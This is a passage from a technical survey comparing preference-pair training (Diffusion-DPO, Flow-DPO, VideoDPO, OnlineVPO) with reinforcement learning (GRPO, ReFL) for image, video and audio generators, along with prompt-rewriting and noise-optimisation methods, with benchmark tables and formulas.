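| *Towards General Preference Alignment*, online and offline DPO | Generator, loss | Fixed or new images; who labels them |
| DGPO and Flow-GRPO | Generator, online training | Loss; sampler; noise levels trained |
| *FlowCPO* and DPO | Generator, pairs | Loss |
| *ToPO* and Diffusion-DPO | Generator, pairs, order of data, number of updates | Loss |

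Liu and colleagues' two versions of DPO give the clearest evidence about online data, and *FlowCPO* and *ToPO* give the clearest evidence about the loss. The two direct comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning disagree, but they used different kinds of generator. The most useful missing experiment would compare the two methods on two different generators while holding everything else constant, which none of these studies does.

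### Human raters

All the results above are automatic scores. Some matched studies use human raters, but they compare direct preference methods with one another. In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025), raters judged two versions of Stable Diffusion XL trained with the same Pick-a-Pic supervision. They preferred the new method overall in 42.9% of judgments and Diffusion-DPO in 36.0%. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), raters compared the original Stable Diffusion XL, a DPO version and a version trained with the paper's method. They preferred the last in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality.

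Neither study tested a generator trained with reinforcement learning. A human test would be especially useful for Tong and colleagues' two versions of Janus-Pro, because one is better at colours and the other at counting, and no automatic score can show which version people would prefer.

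## Preference pairs against reinforcement learning in video and audio generation

The compute needed to generate each training sample matters more to the choice between preference pairs and reinforcement learning in video. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion on 8 H800 GPUs, image flow models on 32 and a text-to-video model on 64, and kept the training clips to 480×480 pixels. Their standard settings call for 12 samples for each of 32 prompts, or 384 clips per iteration. At that rate, about 104 iterations require as many clips as the 40,000 that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated for the entire DPO dataset in *VideoDPO*.

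Reward backpropagation already uses a lot of memory on images, and on video its gradient must pass back through the decoder for many frames. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *OnlineVPO* that ReFL filled an A100 GPU's memory at 68 frames in 240p, or 17 frames in 360p. Their method, an online form of DPO, used three quarters of the memory for 68 frames in 720p, because DPO needs only the reward model's ranking.

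### Appearance, movement and prompt match

People judge a clip on how it looks, how it moves and whether it matches the prompt. These criteria can conflict. A nearly still clip can look excellent because it avoids flicker and distorted limbs, but it has too little motion to be a good video.

Zhang and colleagues measured the conflict with OpenSora, an open text-to-video generator, and VBench, a benchmark that scores videos on many separate qualities. Rewarding movement raised VBench's score for the amount of movement from 44 to 57. But subject consistency, which measures whether the main subject keeps its appearance, fell from 95.4 to 92.1, and aesthetic quality fell from 52.7 to 49.0. Rewarding consistency over time instead raised both subject consistency and aesthetic quality, and left movement almost unchanged at 43.

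Reward models built for single images are worse at predicting which video clip people prefer than a model that judges whole clips. In a test on about 100 prompts, trained annotators picked the best of eight clips, and Zhang and colleagues checked how often each reward model ranked the same clip first. Random guessing would match the annotators' choice 12.5% of the time. ImageReward matched it 14.3% of the time, HPS v2 24.6%, and VideoScore, which judges whole clips, 41.4%.

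VideoScore lost that advantage on clips from newer generators. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (also known as VideoAlign), Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on pairs of clips that people had compared. VideoScore matched people's preferences 71.7% of the time on two-second clips from early generators and 50.2% of the time, which is chance, on clips from newer ones. Xue and colleagues also tried VideoScore but dropped it because its scores were too unstable for training. Better generators make different mistakes, so a video reward model may soon need new human data.

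### How VideoAlign collected and modelled preferences

VideoAlign's training data came from 16,000 prompts and 12 text-to-video generators, six from January 2024 or earlier and six from later that year. The researchers generated 108,000 clips and formed 182,000 pairs, each containing two generators' clips for the same prompt. Professional annotators compared the clips in each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and prompt match, and could declare a tie on any of them.

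The reward model, VideoReward, starts from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. The annotators who made the pairwise choices had also given each clip scores from 1 to 5. At every dataset size, a model trained on the pairwise choices predicted preferences better than one trained on the scores.

VideoReward also learns from ties. With $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two rewards, it sets the probability that clip A wins at

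$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}},$$

with the same formula reversed for B, and leaves the rest of the probability for a tie. (The published version attaches $\theta$ to the wrong term in A's formula; the three probabilities sum to 1 only in this form.) The researchers chose $\theta = 5$. Two clips with equal rewards then tie with probability 67%, and each wins with probability 17%. If A's reward is higher by 2, A wins 60% of the time, B 3%, and the rest are ties. A model trained without ties often gave clearly different scores to clips that annotators considered equal. Used to label training pairs, it would have invented preferences that nobody held.

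Reward models often compute all their scores after processing both the clip and the prompt, so the same clip can get a different visual quality score when the prompt changes. VideoReward avoids this by scoring visual and motion quality before it processes the prompt, and prompt match afterwards.

On 26,500 new pairs from modern generators, VideoReward agreed with people's overall choice 73.6% of the time, excluding ties. VisionReward, the best of the older models, reached 67.6%. On the early, short clips, the two scored almost the same, at 72.9% and 72.4%. The VideoAlign team annotated the modern test set itself, and reward models tend to do best on their developers' own data, as PickScore and HPS v2 did with images.

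### Flow-DPO, reward-weighted regression and guidance

The VideoAlign team then compared ways of training an internal flow-based video generator. They relabelled the training pairs with VideoReward, weighting the three qualities equally. Supervised fine-tuning used only the winners. Reward-weighted regression used ordinary flow training but multiplied each clip's loss by $e^{r}$, so a clip with a reward one point higher counted about 2.7 times as much. Flow-DPO, the version of Diffusion-DPO for flow models, learned from both winners and losers.

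The table gives the VBench total and, for a separate set of prompts called VideoGen-Eval, how often VideoReward preferred each trained generator's clip to the original's:

| Training | VBench total | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.19 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Winners only | 82.31 | 61.27 | 76.13 | 46.35 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 82.27 | 59.05 | 69.70 | 48.35 |
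| Flow-DPO, varying weight | 80.90 | 88.44 | 91.23 | 28.14 |
| Flow-DPO, constant weight | 83.41 | 90.95 | 81.01 | 68.26 |

The two versions of Flow-DPO differ only in how they weight the loss. One uses $\beta(1-t)^2$, which comes from replacing noise with velocity in the loss, and the other uses a constant $\beta$. Since $\beta$ also controls how closely the generator must stay to the original, the varying weight makes this constraint very weak at high noise levels, with only 1% of its full strength at $t=0.9$. The generator trained this way concentrated on high noise levels, and its clips scored very well on appearance and motion but ignored more of the prompt and developed visible artefacts. The constant weight prevented this.

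The constant weight also worked better when prompt match was the only goal. On prompts chosen for their complex content, it won 84.5% of comparisons with the original generator, against 71.8% for the varying weight. Researchers who used the derived formula unchanged could easily conclude that DPO works poorly for video.

The win rates come from the same model that labelled the training pairs, so they show how well each method learned VideoReward's preferences. On VBench, which is more independent, the total for constant-weight Flow-DPO rose by only 0.22, and its quality component fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19, despite the 91% win rate for visual quality. Human raters preferred the Flow-DPO clips to the original generator's, but they did not compare Flow-DPO with the other training methods. The study also has no reinforcement learning run with PPO or GRPO. It shows most clearly that losing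 clips are useful, because the two methods without a term for moving away from them made far smaller gains on visual quality and none on prompt match.

VideoAlign's third method leaves the generator's weights alone. Reward guidance changes the velocity at each sampling step to

$$\tilde v = v - w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r(x_t, y).$$

Sampling runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$ and subtracts the velocity, so the extra term moves the clip towards a higher reward. The factor $w$ sets the strength. To avoid sending gradients through the decoder, the researchers trained a small reward model on noisy latents, using a few early layers of the video generator. A user can choose the balance of the three qualities for each clip:

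| What the user asks for | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt match only | 60.6 | 46.5 | 70.4 |
| 80% prompt match, 10% each for appearance and motion | 66.5 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Appearance and motion equally, no weight on prompt match | 86.4 | 93.2 | 26.7 |

With all the weight on prompt match, guidance scored 70.4% on that quality, slightly above the 65.5% of a Flow-DPO version trained for prompt match alone. No tested guidance setting came close to Flow-DPO on all three qualities at once. Guidance looks competitive when a user cares mostly about one quality, but it has to compute a gradient at nearly every step of generating each clip.

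### Pairs made once and pairs made during training

*VideoDPO* builds its pairs before training begins. The generator makes four clips for each of 10,000 human-written prompts, and an automatic score called OmniScore rates each clip's appearance, consistency over time and match to the prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring clips for each prompt become the pair. Using every possible pair from the four clips gave a lower VBench total, 81.32 instead of 81.93.

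*VideoDPO* gives more weight to pairs whose clips have unusual, clearly different scores than to pairs of nearly identical clips. If $p$ is the typical frequency of the two clips' scores in the dataset, the weight is proportional to $p^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.72$, a pair that is ten times rarer counts about 5.2 times as much. Removing the least distinct pairs was worse than keeping them, probably because their prompts disappeared too. Dropping 75% of the pairs left the generator below its starting score.

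On VideoCrafter2, the method raised the VBench total from 80.44 to 81.93, while training on the winners alone lowered it to 78.78. Plain DPO reportedly reached 80.89, which would mean that most of the gain came from the weighting. The 80.89 figure may be unreliable, however, because the VBench scores listed for two settings of $\alpha$ match those listed for two different numbers of clips per prompt to two decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

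DPO raised VideoCrafter2's total VBench score, but some of the separate scores fell. The model improved at showing several objects (from 40.7 to 52.3), spatial relations (35.9 to 48.7) and scenes (55.3 to 71.1), all of which can be judged from a single frame. Its scores fell for smoothness of motion (97.7 to 92.2) and amount of movement (42.5 to 32.6). The other two generators in the study didn't decline on both motion measures, so DPO doesn't always have this effect. Because OmniScore was inspired by VBench, the improvement in the total also partly reflects training on criteria similar to the benchmark's.

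*OnlineVPO* makes new pairs at every training step. VideoScore chooses the best and worst of several new clips, and every 200 steps the current generator replaces the reference model. Zhang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on OpenSora, using VideoScore each time:

| Training | Amount of movement | Subject consistency | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 95.35 | 52.74 |
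| ReFL | 40.0 | 96.59 | 51.84 |
| DPO on pairs made in advance | 28.0 | 97.07 | 53.28 |
| *OnlineVPO* | 43.0 | 97.58 | 55.37 |

DPO on fixed pairs made the clips more consistent but removed over a third of their movement. *OnlineVPO* improved consistency further and kept almost all of the movement. The new pairs may not explain all of the difference, because *OnlineVPO* also replaces its reference model during training, while the fixed-pair run followed the standard DPO procedure and kept the same one. Replacing the reference clearly matters, since aesthetic quality dropped to 51.3, below the untrained generator, when Zhang and colleagues did so every 400 steps instead of every 200. Kang and colleagues' moving reference for images gave a similar improvement, but only up to a point.

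Training on new pairs doesn't reliably preserve movement either. On another generator, CogVideoX-2B, *OnlineVPO* raised subject consistency from 92.8 to 94.6 but cut the amount of movement from 55.6 to 39.4. The reward is a more likely cause than the loss, because the main experiments rewarded consistency over time, and a video with no movement is perfectly consistent.

### GRPO on video

DanceGRPO trains video generators much as Flow-GRPO trains image generators, but it starts all the clips in a group from the same noise, because different starting noises led to unstable training and reward hacking.

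Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, an open text-to-video generator, with VideoAlign's reward model. HunyuanVideo's visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion score from 1.37 to 3.85, which they report as gains of 56% and 181%. These percentages mean little because only differences between reward scores matter. Adding 10 to every motion score would reduce the 181% to 22% without changing any predicted preference. They also used these scores as the training reward. They trained SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given image, on motion alone because the image already fixes most of the appearance, and report a gain of 91%.

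Xue and colleagues left out the prompt-match score because it was unstable, and they dropped the KL penalty because it seemed to make little difference. This combination is risky because in VideoAlign's test of the varying weight, the generator improved most on motion and lost most on prompt match. In Xue and colleagues' human evaluation, which used 200 prompts for each of the two video generators, raters preferred the trained versions to the originals. This supports using GRPO to improve video, but the evaluation didn't compare GRPO with DPO.

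Newer methods aim to reduce the computation that training requires. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that preference objectives often make video training unstable, computationally demanding and hard to scale, and describes BranchGRPO as a variant that needs less computation to generate its training clips. The survey discusses VideoDPO and BranchGRPO under the same heading, so its criticism does not favor either preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

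### ByteDance's conflicting rankings

*Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on its commercial video generator, makes the most direct claim about which method works best on video. It describes a form of reward backpropagation that is similar to ReFL but maximises the combined score of several reward models. ByteDance reports that this was "the most efficient and effective approach" in experiments comparing it with DPO, PPO and GRPO.

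The report describes the set-up behind that claim in some detail. One reward model scores prompt match and structural stability, another scores motion, and a third scores the aesthetics of key frames. Annotators chose the best and worst clips on one quality at a time, and the best clip couldn't be worse on the other qualities. Training alternated between the generator and the reward models over several rounds, and the published curves show every reward rising.

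ByteDance's report describes the comparison without giving scores, compute budgets or settings for the losing methods, so readers have to take the result on trust. Seedance 1.0 led Artificial Analysis's public text-to-video ranking in June 2025, with a rating of 1314 against 1253 for Google's Veo 3 Preview. But voters there compare finished products, which differ in data, architecture and size as well as tuning method.

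Two papers with ByteDance co-authors rank online DPO and ReFL differently. *OnlineVPO* found online DPO better than ReFL on video. *DanceGRPO* compared both with GRPO, but only on images, training Stable Diffusion to raise its HPS v2.1 score from 0.239. GRPO raised the score to 0.365 and ReFL to 0.357, while online DPO, modelled on *OnlineVPO*, raised it only to 0.241.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each study measured success. *DanceGRPO* reported the score it trained on, and reward backpropagation is very good at raising such a score. *OnlineVPO* tested on VBench instead, and its ReFL run gained reward and then collapsed. Seedance's developers could correct their reward models between rounds, which should make a collapse less likely. If so, reward backpropagation would suit a company that can keep collecting human judgments and has enough memory to run it, while a small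 team with one public reward model would be safer with online DPO. None of the three studies tests this directly.

ByteDance did use DPO in Seedance 1.0 to train the language model that turns a user's prompt into a detailed caption. The model learned from pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites. Such pairs are easy to make and their errors are easy to recognise, so the case for DPO is stronger there than for whole videos.

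### Sound and music

Early work on audio used both preference pairs and reinforcement learning. Tango 2, a text-to-audio system from 2024, used preference pairs to train a diffusion model called Tango with the Diffusion-DPO loss. Its developers made the pairs automatically. The losing clips were meant to omit a sound from the prompt or put the sounds in the wrong order. For example, if the prompt described a dog barking before a door slams, the losing clip might contain only the barking. Tango 2 did better than Tango in both automatic tests and human ratings.

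MusicRL, which Google researchers published in the same year, used reinforcement learning on MusicLM, an autoregressive music generator. One version learned from automatic rewards for prompt match and audio quality. Another learned from a reward model trained on 300,000 pairwise choices by MusicLM's users. Human raters preferred both versions to the original MusicLM, and their favorite was a third version that combined the two kinds of reward.

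These results don't show whether DPO or reinforcement learning works better, because the two systems used different kinds of generator, made different kinds of sound and got their preferences from different sources. They do suggest that DPO is convenient for definite errors that developers can build into a losing clip, such as a missing or misplaced sound. Reinforcement learning may be more convenient for musical taste, which is harder to fake, and MusicRL drew on a large number of real listeners. GRPO has since been applied to audio, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists speech enhancement among its applications.

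## Changing the prompt and leaving the generator fixed

People often type short prompts, while image generators learn from captions that are usually longer and more descriptive. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *POET* that this mismatch explains many disappointing images. A language model can supply the missing description, and developers can train it to do so with the same algorithms they use to tune generators.

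### How a rewriter learns

Suppose a user asks for "a green bench and a red car". The rewriter, a language model, proposes several longer prompts. The generator draws an image from each one, and a reward model scores how well the image matches the original request. Training then makes the better rewrites more likely and the worse ones less likely. With $\phi$ for the rewriter's weights and $y'$ for the new prompt, the objective is

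$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid y)}\Big[r\big(G_\theta(\tau(y'),z),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Training changes the rewriter's weights $\phi$ and leaves the generator's weights $\theta$ fixed. The reward depends on the user's prompt $y$, not the rewritten prompt $y'$, because otherwise the rewriter could shorten the request to "a green bench" and get a perfect score.

A rewriter is easier to train than a diffusion or flow model in one respect, because it gives every text an exact probability. PPO, GRPO and DPO therefore need no random sampler or estimates from denoising errors. The generator doesn't have to supply gradients either, so it can be a black box. Rewriting is an input-side method whichever of these algorithms trains the rewriter.

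A mediocre rewrite can outscore a better one if its starting noise happens to be favorable. *SCOPE* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same random seed for every rewrite of a prompt, which makes the comparison fairer but tests each rewrite on only one noise sample. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (Ye, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generates three images for each of four rewrites and compares their average scores. The averages are more reliable but require 12 images per prompt.

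### From attractive images to accurate ones

Promptist, an early prompt rewriter from 2022, started with supervised training of the small language model GPT-2, then used PPO with rewards based on the generated images. NeuroPrompts followed in 2023. Both mainly made images more attractive, while later rewriters try to make images match the request.

*RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to reason about a scene before writing a prompt for it. Given "a photo of a dog above a cow", the model writes a prompt that puts the dog in the air and specifies a high-angle shot. The generator receives this prompt without the reasoning.

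The 9,000 training prompts came from filling templates based on GenEval's with 288 everyday objects and removing any prompts that overlapped with the test. The rewriter used 8,000 of these for supervised training and the other 1,000 for GRPO, with four rewrites per prompt and FLUX.1-dev as the generator. Half of the image reward came from ImageReward and half from GPT-4V's judgment of quality and match to the prompt. Each rewrite also gained or lost one point for its format and another for whether its length was between 15 and 77 tokens. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so once all four rewrites follow these rules, the extra points cancel out and only the images affect the update. Both training stages together took about six hours on eight A100 GPUs.

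These are the GenEval scores with FLUX.1-dev:

| Rewriter | Overall | Position | Counting | Two objects in two colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no further training | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, no further training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Supervised training only | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| GRPO only | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
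| RePrompt (both) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Position accounted for nearly 70% of the overall gain. Without further training, Qwen2.5-3B improved position but made counting much worse, so its overall gain was small. RePrompt kept counting slightly above its original level and did better overall than GPT-4. RePrompt increased the time per image from 20 to 30 seconds on an A100.

Wu and colleagues didn't train on GenEval's detector, so their result avoids one weakness of Flow-GRPO's. But their training prompts closely resemble the test prompts. The gains were smaller on T2I-CompBench, which has more varied prompts. The position score rose from 0.249 to 0.330 and the object-count score from 0.610 to 0.650, while the texture score stayed the same.

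### Training the rewriter on preference pairs

POET trains its rewriter with DPO over several rounds. In each round, the rewriter writes several prompts for each request, and the generator makes an image from each one. A vision-language model then compares the images in pairs on quality, overall match to the request, and details such as counts and positions. An image gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. The prompts behind the images with the highest and lowest scores become the preferred and rejected texts in the DPO loss.

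Chen and colleagues skip supervised training because, in early tests, it made the rewriter explore less and overfit the training prompts. But RePrompt benefited from supervised training. Model size may explain the difference, since POET's main rewriter, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, probably needs fewer examples of a good prompt than a 3-billion-parameter model.

They also say they chose DPO over GRPO because GRPO needs a reliable numerical reward and because Tong and colleagues found that DPO does better on prompts like those in training. Neither reason seems decisive. The points from the comparisons already add up to a numerical score that GRPO could use, and Tong and colleagues trained an image model, not a rewriter.

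The results don't settle the choice either. POET raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.79, and RePrompt raised it from 0.66 to 0.76, so the gains are almost the same. A language model with a few examples in its instructions, but no training in rewriting prompts, raised the score to 0.74, nearly half of POET's gain. The size of the rewriter mattered little. With FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of the generator, a 3-billion-parameter rewriter raised the score from 0.67 to 0.73, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.75.

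Human annotators also evaluated POET by comparing images that FLUX.1-dev generated from original Pick-a-Pic prompts and from POET's rewrites. They preferred the images from the rewrites 61.8% of the time for match to the request and 55.2% of the time for image quality.

A rewriter trained with one generator can often help another. RePrompt was trained with FLUX.1-dev, but it also raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.69 to 0.75 and that of PixArt-Σ, an older and weaker generator, from 0.54 to 0.62. Chen and colleagues likewise found only small losses when they switched generators.

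In one exception, Jiao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 with the rewriter supplied with another generator, Z-Image. The GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.42, although the T2I-CompBench average rose slightly. Even the score for drawing a single object fell, from 0.98 to 0.58. Stable Diffusion 3 can clearly draw single objects, so the new prompts were probably in a form that it handles badly.

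### Credit for parts of a prompt

GRPO gives every token of a rewrite the same advantage, even if one phrase fixed the image and another had no effect. SCOPE varies the advantage by phrase. The rewriter marks the boundaries between phrases as it writes, for example "a green bench on the left | a bright red car on the right", and a program removes the marks before the prompt goes to the generator.

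For each phrase, SCOPE averages the change in its tokens' log-probabilities since the start of the update. If this average is $b$, the phrase's raw weight is $e^{\beta b}$, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. SCOPE then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the prompt. If a prompt consists of two phrases of equal length with raw weights of 1.2 and 0.9, their final weights are about 1.14 and 0.86. SCOPE multiplies the advantage of the whole rewrite by these weights, so an advantage of 1.34 becomes 1.53 for the first phrase and 1.15 for the second.

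These weights favour the phrase whose probability has risen most during the update, which is at best an indirect clue to which phrase improved the image. But they let SCOPE work without extra images or a separate reward for each phrase.

| Rewriting method, GenEval score | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| RePrompt | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
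| Plain GRPO | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SCOPE | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

SCOPE and plain GRPO used the same 8-billion-parameter rewriter and reward, so the comparison between them is the most informative. On Qwen-Image, SCOPE's score fell to 0.86 with random phrase boundaries and to 0.87 with fixed groups of three tokens. Both scores are below plain GRPO's, so the weighting seems to help only when the boundaries follow the meaning.

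The absolute scores for both methods are probably inflated, because the reward used the evaluation models from GenEval and T2I-CompBench. The comparison with RePrompt is also less fair, because RePrompt's scores for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev come from the original study, which used a smaller rewriter and a different reward.

Rewriting was less dependable on Qwen-Image, the strongest of the three generators. When Jiao and colleagues used RePrompt's recipe to train a rewriter for Qwen-Image, the GenEval score was lower than with no rewriting. On T2I-CompBench, plain GRPO and RePrompt both averaged about 0.625, slightly below the 0.628 for the original prompts, while SCOPE reached 0.667.

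### Reasoning outside a compact generator

A rewriter can also do some of the reasoning that a small generator can't. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Swift-Image, a 6-billion-parameter generator that creates and edits images. A separate model, the Prompt Enhancer, turns each request into a detailed description. It rewrites simple requests directly and reasons first about those that are ambiguous or need knowledge or a planned layout.

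The Prompt Enhancer first learns from examples prepared with a stronger model. For some difficult requests, the developers first produce the desired image, and the stronger model then writes a prompt describing it, so the example contains a worked-out plan for the image. At this stage, the enhancer gets no feedback on the images its own rewrites would produce.

GRPO then trains the enhancer while the generator stays fixed. A text reward depends on whether the rewrite keeps the requested wording and spatial relations and is factually correct. An image reward depends on whether the generator can turn the rewrite into a good picture. Each reward is standardised within the group before they are combined, so a reward with a larger numerical range doesn't dominate.

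On Qwen-Image-Bench, a test of practical image generation, the enhancer raised the 6-billion-parameter model's score from 51.1 to 56.3. It raised a 3-billion-parameter version's score from 49.3 to 55.4, well above the larger model's score without it. The gain was much greater on CPI-Intelligent, a set of editing tasks that need knowledge and planning, where the larger model's score rose from 2.26 to 4.23 out of 5. On five more general editing benchmarks, the average rose only from 4.16 to 4.33.

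This pattern makes sense because a language model can identify which objects belong in a historical scene, and the generator then only has to draw them. But the main results compare the system with and without the enhancer, so they don't show how much GRPO added to the supervised training.

### Optimising the embedding directly

A rewriter can change the prompt embedding only by choosing different words. Ye, Wedel and Zhang (2025), in *IPGO*, add trainable vectors before and after the prompt's own:

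$$\mathcal{E} = [\,V_{\mathrm{pre}},\ \tau(y),\ V_{\mathrm{suff}}\,].$$

The reward's gradient passes back through the generator, as in reward backpropagation, but it updates only the added vectors while the generator and text encoder stay fixed.

Vectors that could take any value might make training unstable or overwhelm the prompt, so IPGO restricts them. It builds each set by mixing a few trainable basis vectors and rotating the result:

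$$V = R_2 R_1 E Z.$$

The basis vectors in $E$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The mixing coefficients in $Z$ must lie between −1 and 1, and the rotations $R_1$ and $R_2$ each have one trainable angle. The average of the whole sequence must equal the average of the original prompt embedding, so the added vectors must also have that average.

IPGO can train new vectors for every prompt. A variant called IPGO+ trains one set for a batch of prompts and uses attention to adapt it to each one, without adding parameters. Ye, Wedel and Zhang compared both with several methods that change the generator or its text encoder, all on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

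| Method | What it trains | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| IPGO and IPGO+ | Added vectors | 0.47 million |
| DRaFT-1 | Adapter in the generator | 0.60 million |
| DDPO | Adapter in the generator | 0.79 million |
| TextCraftor | Text encoder | 123 million |

The test used 900 prompts and three rewards: an aesthetic predictor, CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS v2. When trained separately for each prompt, IPGO beat its competitors in over 99% of cases. In batch training, IPGO+ beat the two strongest competitors, TextCraftor and DRaFT-1, in 75% of cases with the same batch size and number of GPUs. IPGO ran on one L4 GPU and used at most 12 GB of memory, while TextCraftor needed a larger A100.

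These wins are higher scores on the rewards that guided the training, so they don't show that people prefer the images. Per-prompt training also optimises for one starting noise and has to run again for every new request, whereas a fine-tuned generator needs training only once. The 75% figure is therefore more useful for judging IPGO as an alternative to fine-tuning. IPGO trains far fewer parameters than TextCraftor but only slightly fewer than DRaFT-1. Its clearer advantage over DRaFT-1 is that it leaves the generator unchanged.

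ReNeg learns a different embedding, the one for the negative prompt. Many diffusion models make two predictions at each step, one for the user's prompt and one for a negative prompt, which may be empty or list faults such as "blurry". The sampler combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\mathrm{neg}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{neg}}),$$

where $s$ is usually greater than 1. This moves the image away from the negative prompt. ReNeg uses a reward to learn the negative embedding instead of relying on someone to list the right faults. A small change can have a large effect. If $s = 7$, a change in the negative prediction alters the combined one by six times as much, in the opposite direction. The negative embedding need not mention the user's subject, so one learned version could serve many prompts.

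### What the generator is able to draw

A better prompt can bring out abilities the generator already has, but it can't add new ones. A failed image doesn't show whether the ability is missing. Qwen-Image drew an ordinary orange when the original prompt asked for a white one, but drew a white one after SCOPE rewrote the prompt. The rise in FLUX.1-dev's position score from 0.18 to 0.62 likewise suggests that many of its failures came from the wording.

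With RePrompt's rewriter, PixArt-Σ scored only 0.40 on position, compared with 0.62 for FLUX.1-dev. Stable Diffusion 3's counting score fell from 0.62 to 0.60. Stating the number more clearly may not help a generator that can't reliably keep several similar objects separate, and extra description can interfere with the count.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, POET raised the position score from 0.24 to 0.57 by rewriting prompts, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.99 by changing the weights. Part of that gap comes from the reward, because Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval's detector and POET didn't. SCOPE, which used GenEval's evaluation models, raised Stable Diffusion 3's score from 0.23 to 0.83. A rewriter with a more closely matched reward can therefore close much of the gap, but there is no evidence yet that it can close all of it.

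### Drift from the user's meaning

Rewriting can also produce a better-looking picture of something the user didn't ask for. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, measured this with DSG, a benchmark that breaks each prompt into simple questions. For the bench and car, these might ask whether there is a car and whether it is red. If there is no car, both answers count as failures. The table shows the percentage of requirements that the images met, with the average aesthetic score in the last column:

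| Rewriter | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1-dev | Janus-Pro | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 65.1 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 5.51 |
| Promptist | 55.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 6.06 |
| NeuroPrompts | 50.2 | 59.0 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 6.23 |
| TARA | 69.9 | 73.2 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 5.50 |

Promptist and NeuroPrompts made the images more attractive but less accurate on every generator. Accuracy fell most on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and barely fell on Janus-Pro.

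POET's experiments show how the choice of reward can cause such drift. Adding an aesthetic reward raised FLUX.1-schnell's win rate against DALL·E 3 on aesthetics from 47.6% to 81.8%, but lowered its win rate on matching the request from 56.1% to 42.4%. The rewriter had learned to add objects and ornaments that drew attention away from the main subject. The original prompts had a similar win rate on matching the request, so the aesthetic reward roughly cancelled the accuracy gained from rewriting.

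Checking each part of the request separately can limit drift. Ye and colleagues point out that an overall similarity score can stay high even when the image omits a tiger's crown or gets its coat colour wrong. They represent the request as a graph of objects and relations, with attributes attached to their objects, as in "gold crown". Their rewriter deletes, reorders or inserts words based on this graph, and the reward measures how well the finished image matches the same graph. This encourages small edits but doesn't guarantee that every detail survives.

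TARA, the method from Liu and colleagues, first generates an image from the user's prompt, and a vision-language model identifies which requirements the image fails. A language model then writes one new prompt with a different repair for each type of error. For example, it corrects a wrong count by stating the number explicitly and adding instructions to separate the objects, and it corrects a misplaced object by describing the layout more clearly. TARA generates one image from the new prompt and keeps it only if it meets more of the requirements; otherwise it returns the original. Always keeping the new image lowered the score by 3.6 points.

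The final check uses the same vision-language model as the main test, which gives TARA an advantage in the table. Four models not used in the repairs also scored TARA 2.4 to 3.2 points above VisualPrompter, the strongest competing method. In a human evaluation with 100 sampled cases, raters preferred TARA's images for accuracy 62% of the time and the originals 18% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the rest tied. On FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 58% and 20%. TARA generated an average of 1.64 images per prompt and took 16.0 seconds, compared with 13.7 seconds for the original prompt alone.

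## Choosing or correcting the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image. A reward can therefore guide the choice of noise, and so the image, without changing the weights or the prompt. In theory, this can match ideal fine-tuning.

### Why reweighting the noise is enough in theory

The KL-regularised objective has an ideal solution $\pi^*$, which multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, prove that a frozen generator produces exactly this distribution if its starting noise comes from the right place. For a fixed prompt, let $G(z)$ be the image made from noise $z$, and let $p_0$ be the usual Gaussian distribution of the noise. The new noise distribution is

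$$q^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(G(z))}{\beta}\right).$$

For any set of images $A$, the probability that the generator now produces a member of $A$ is

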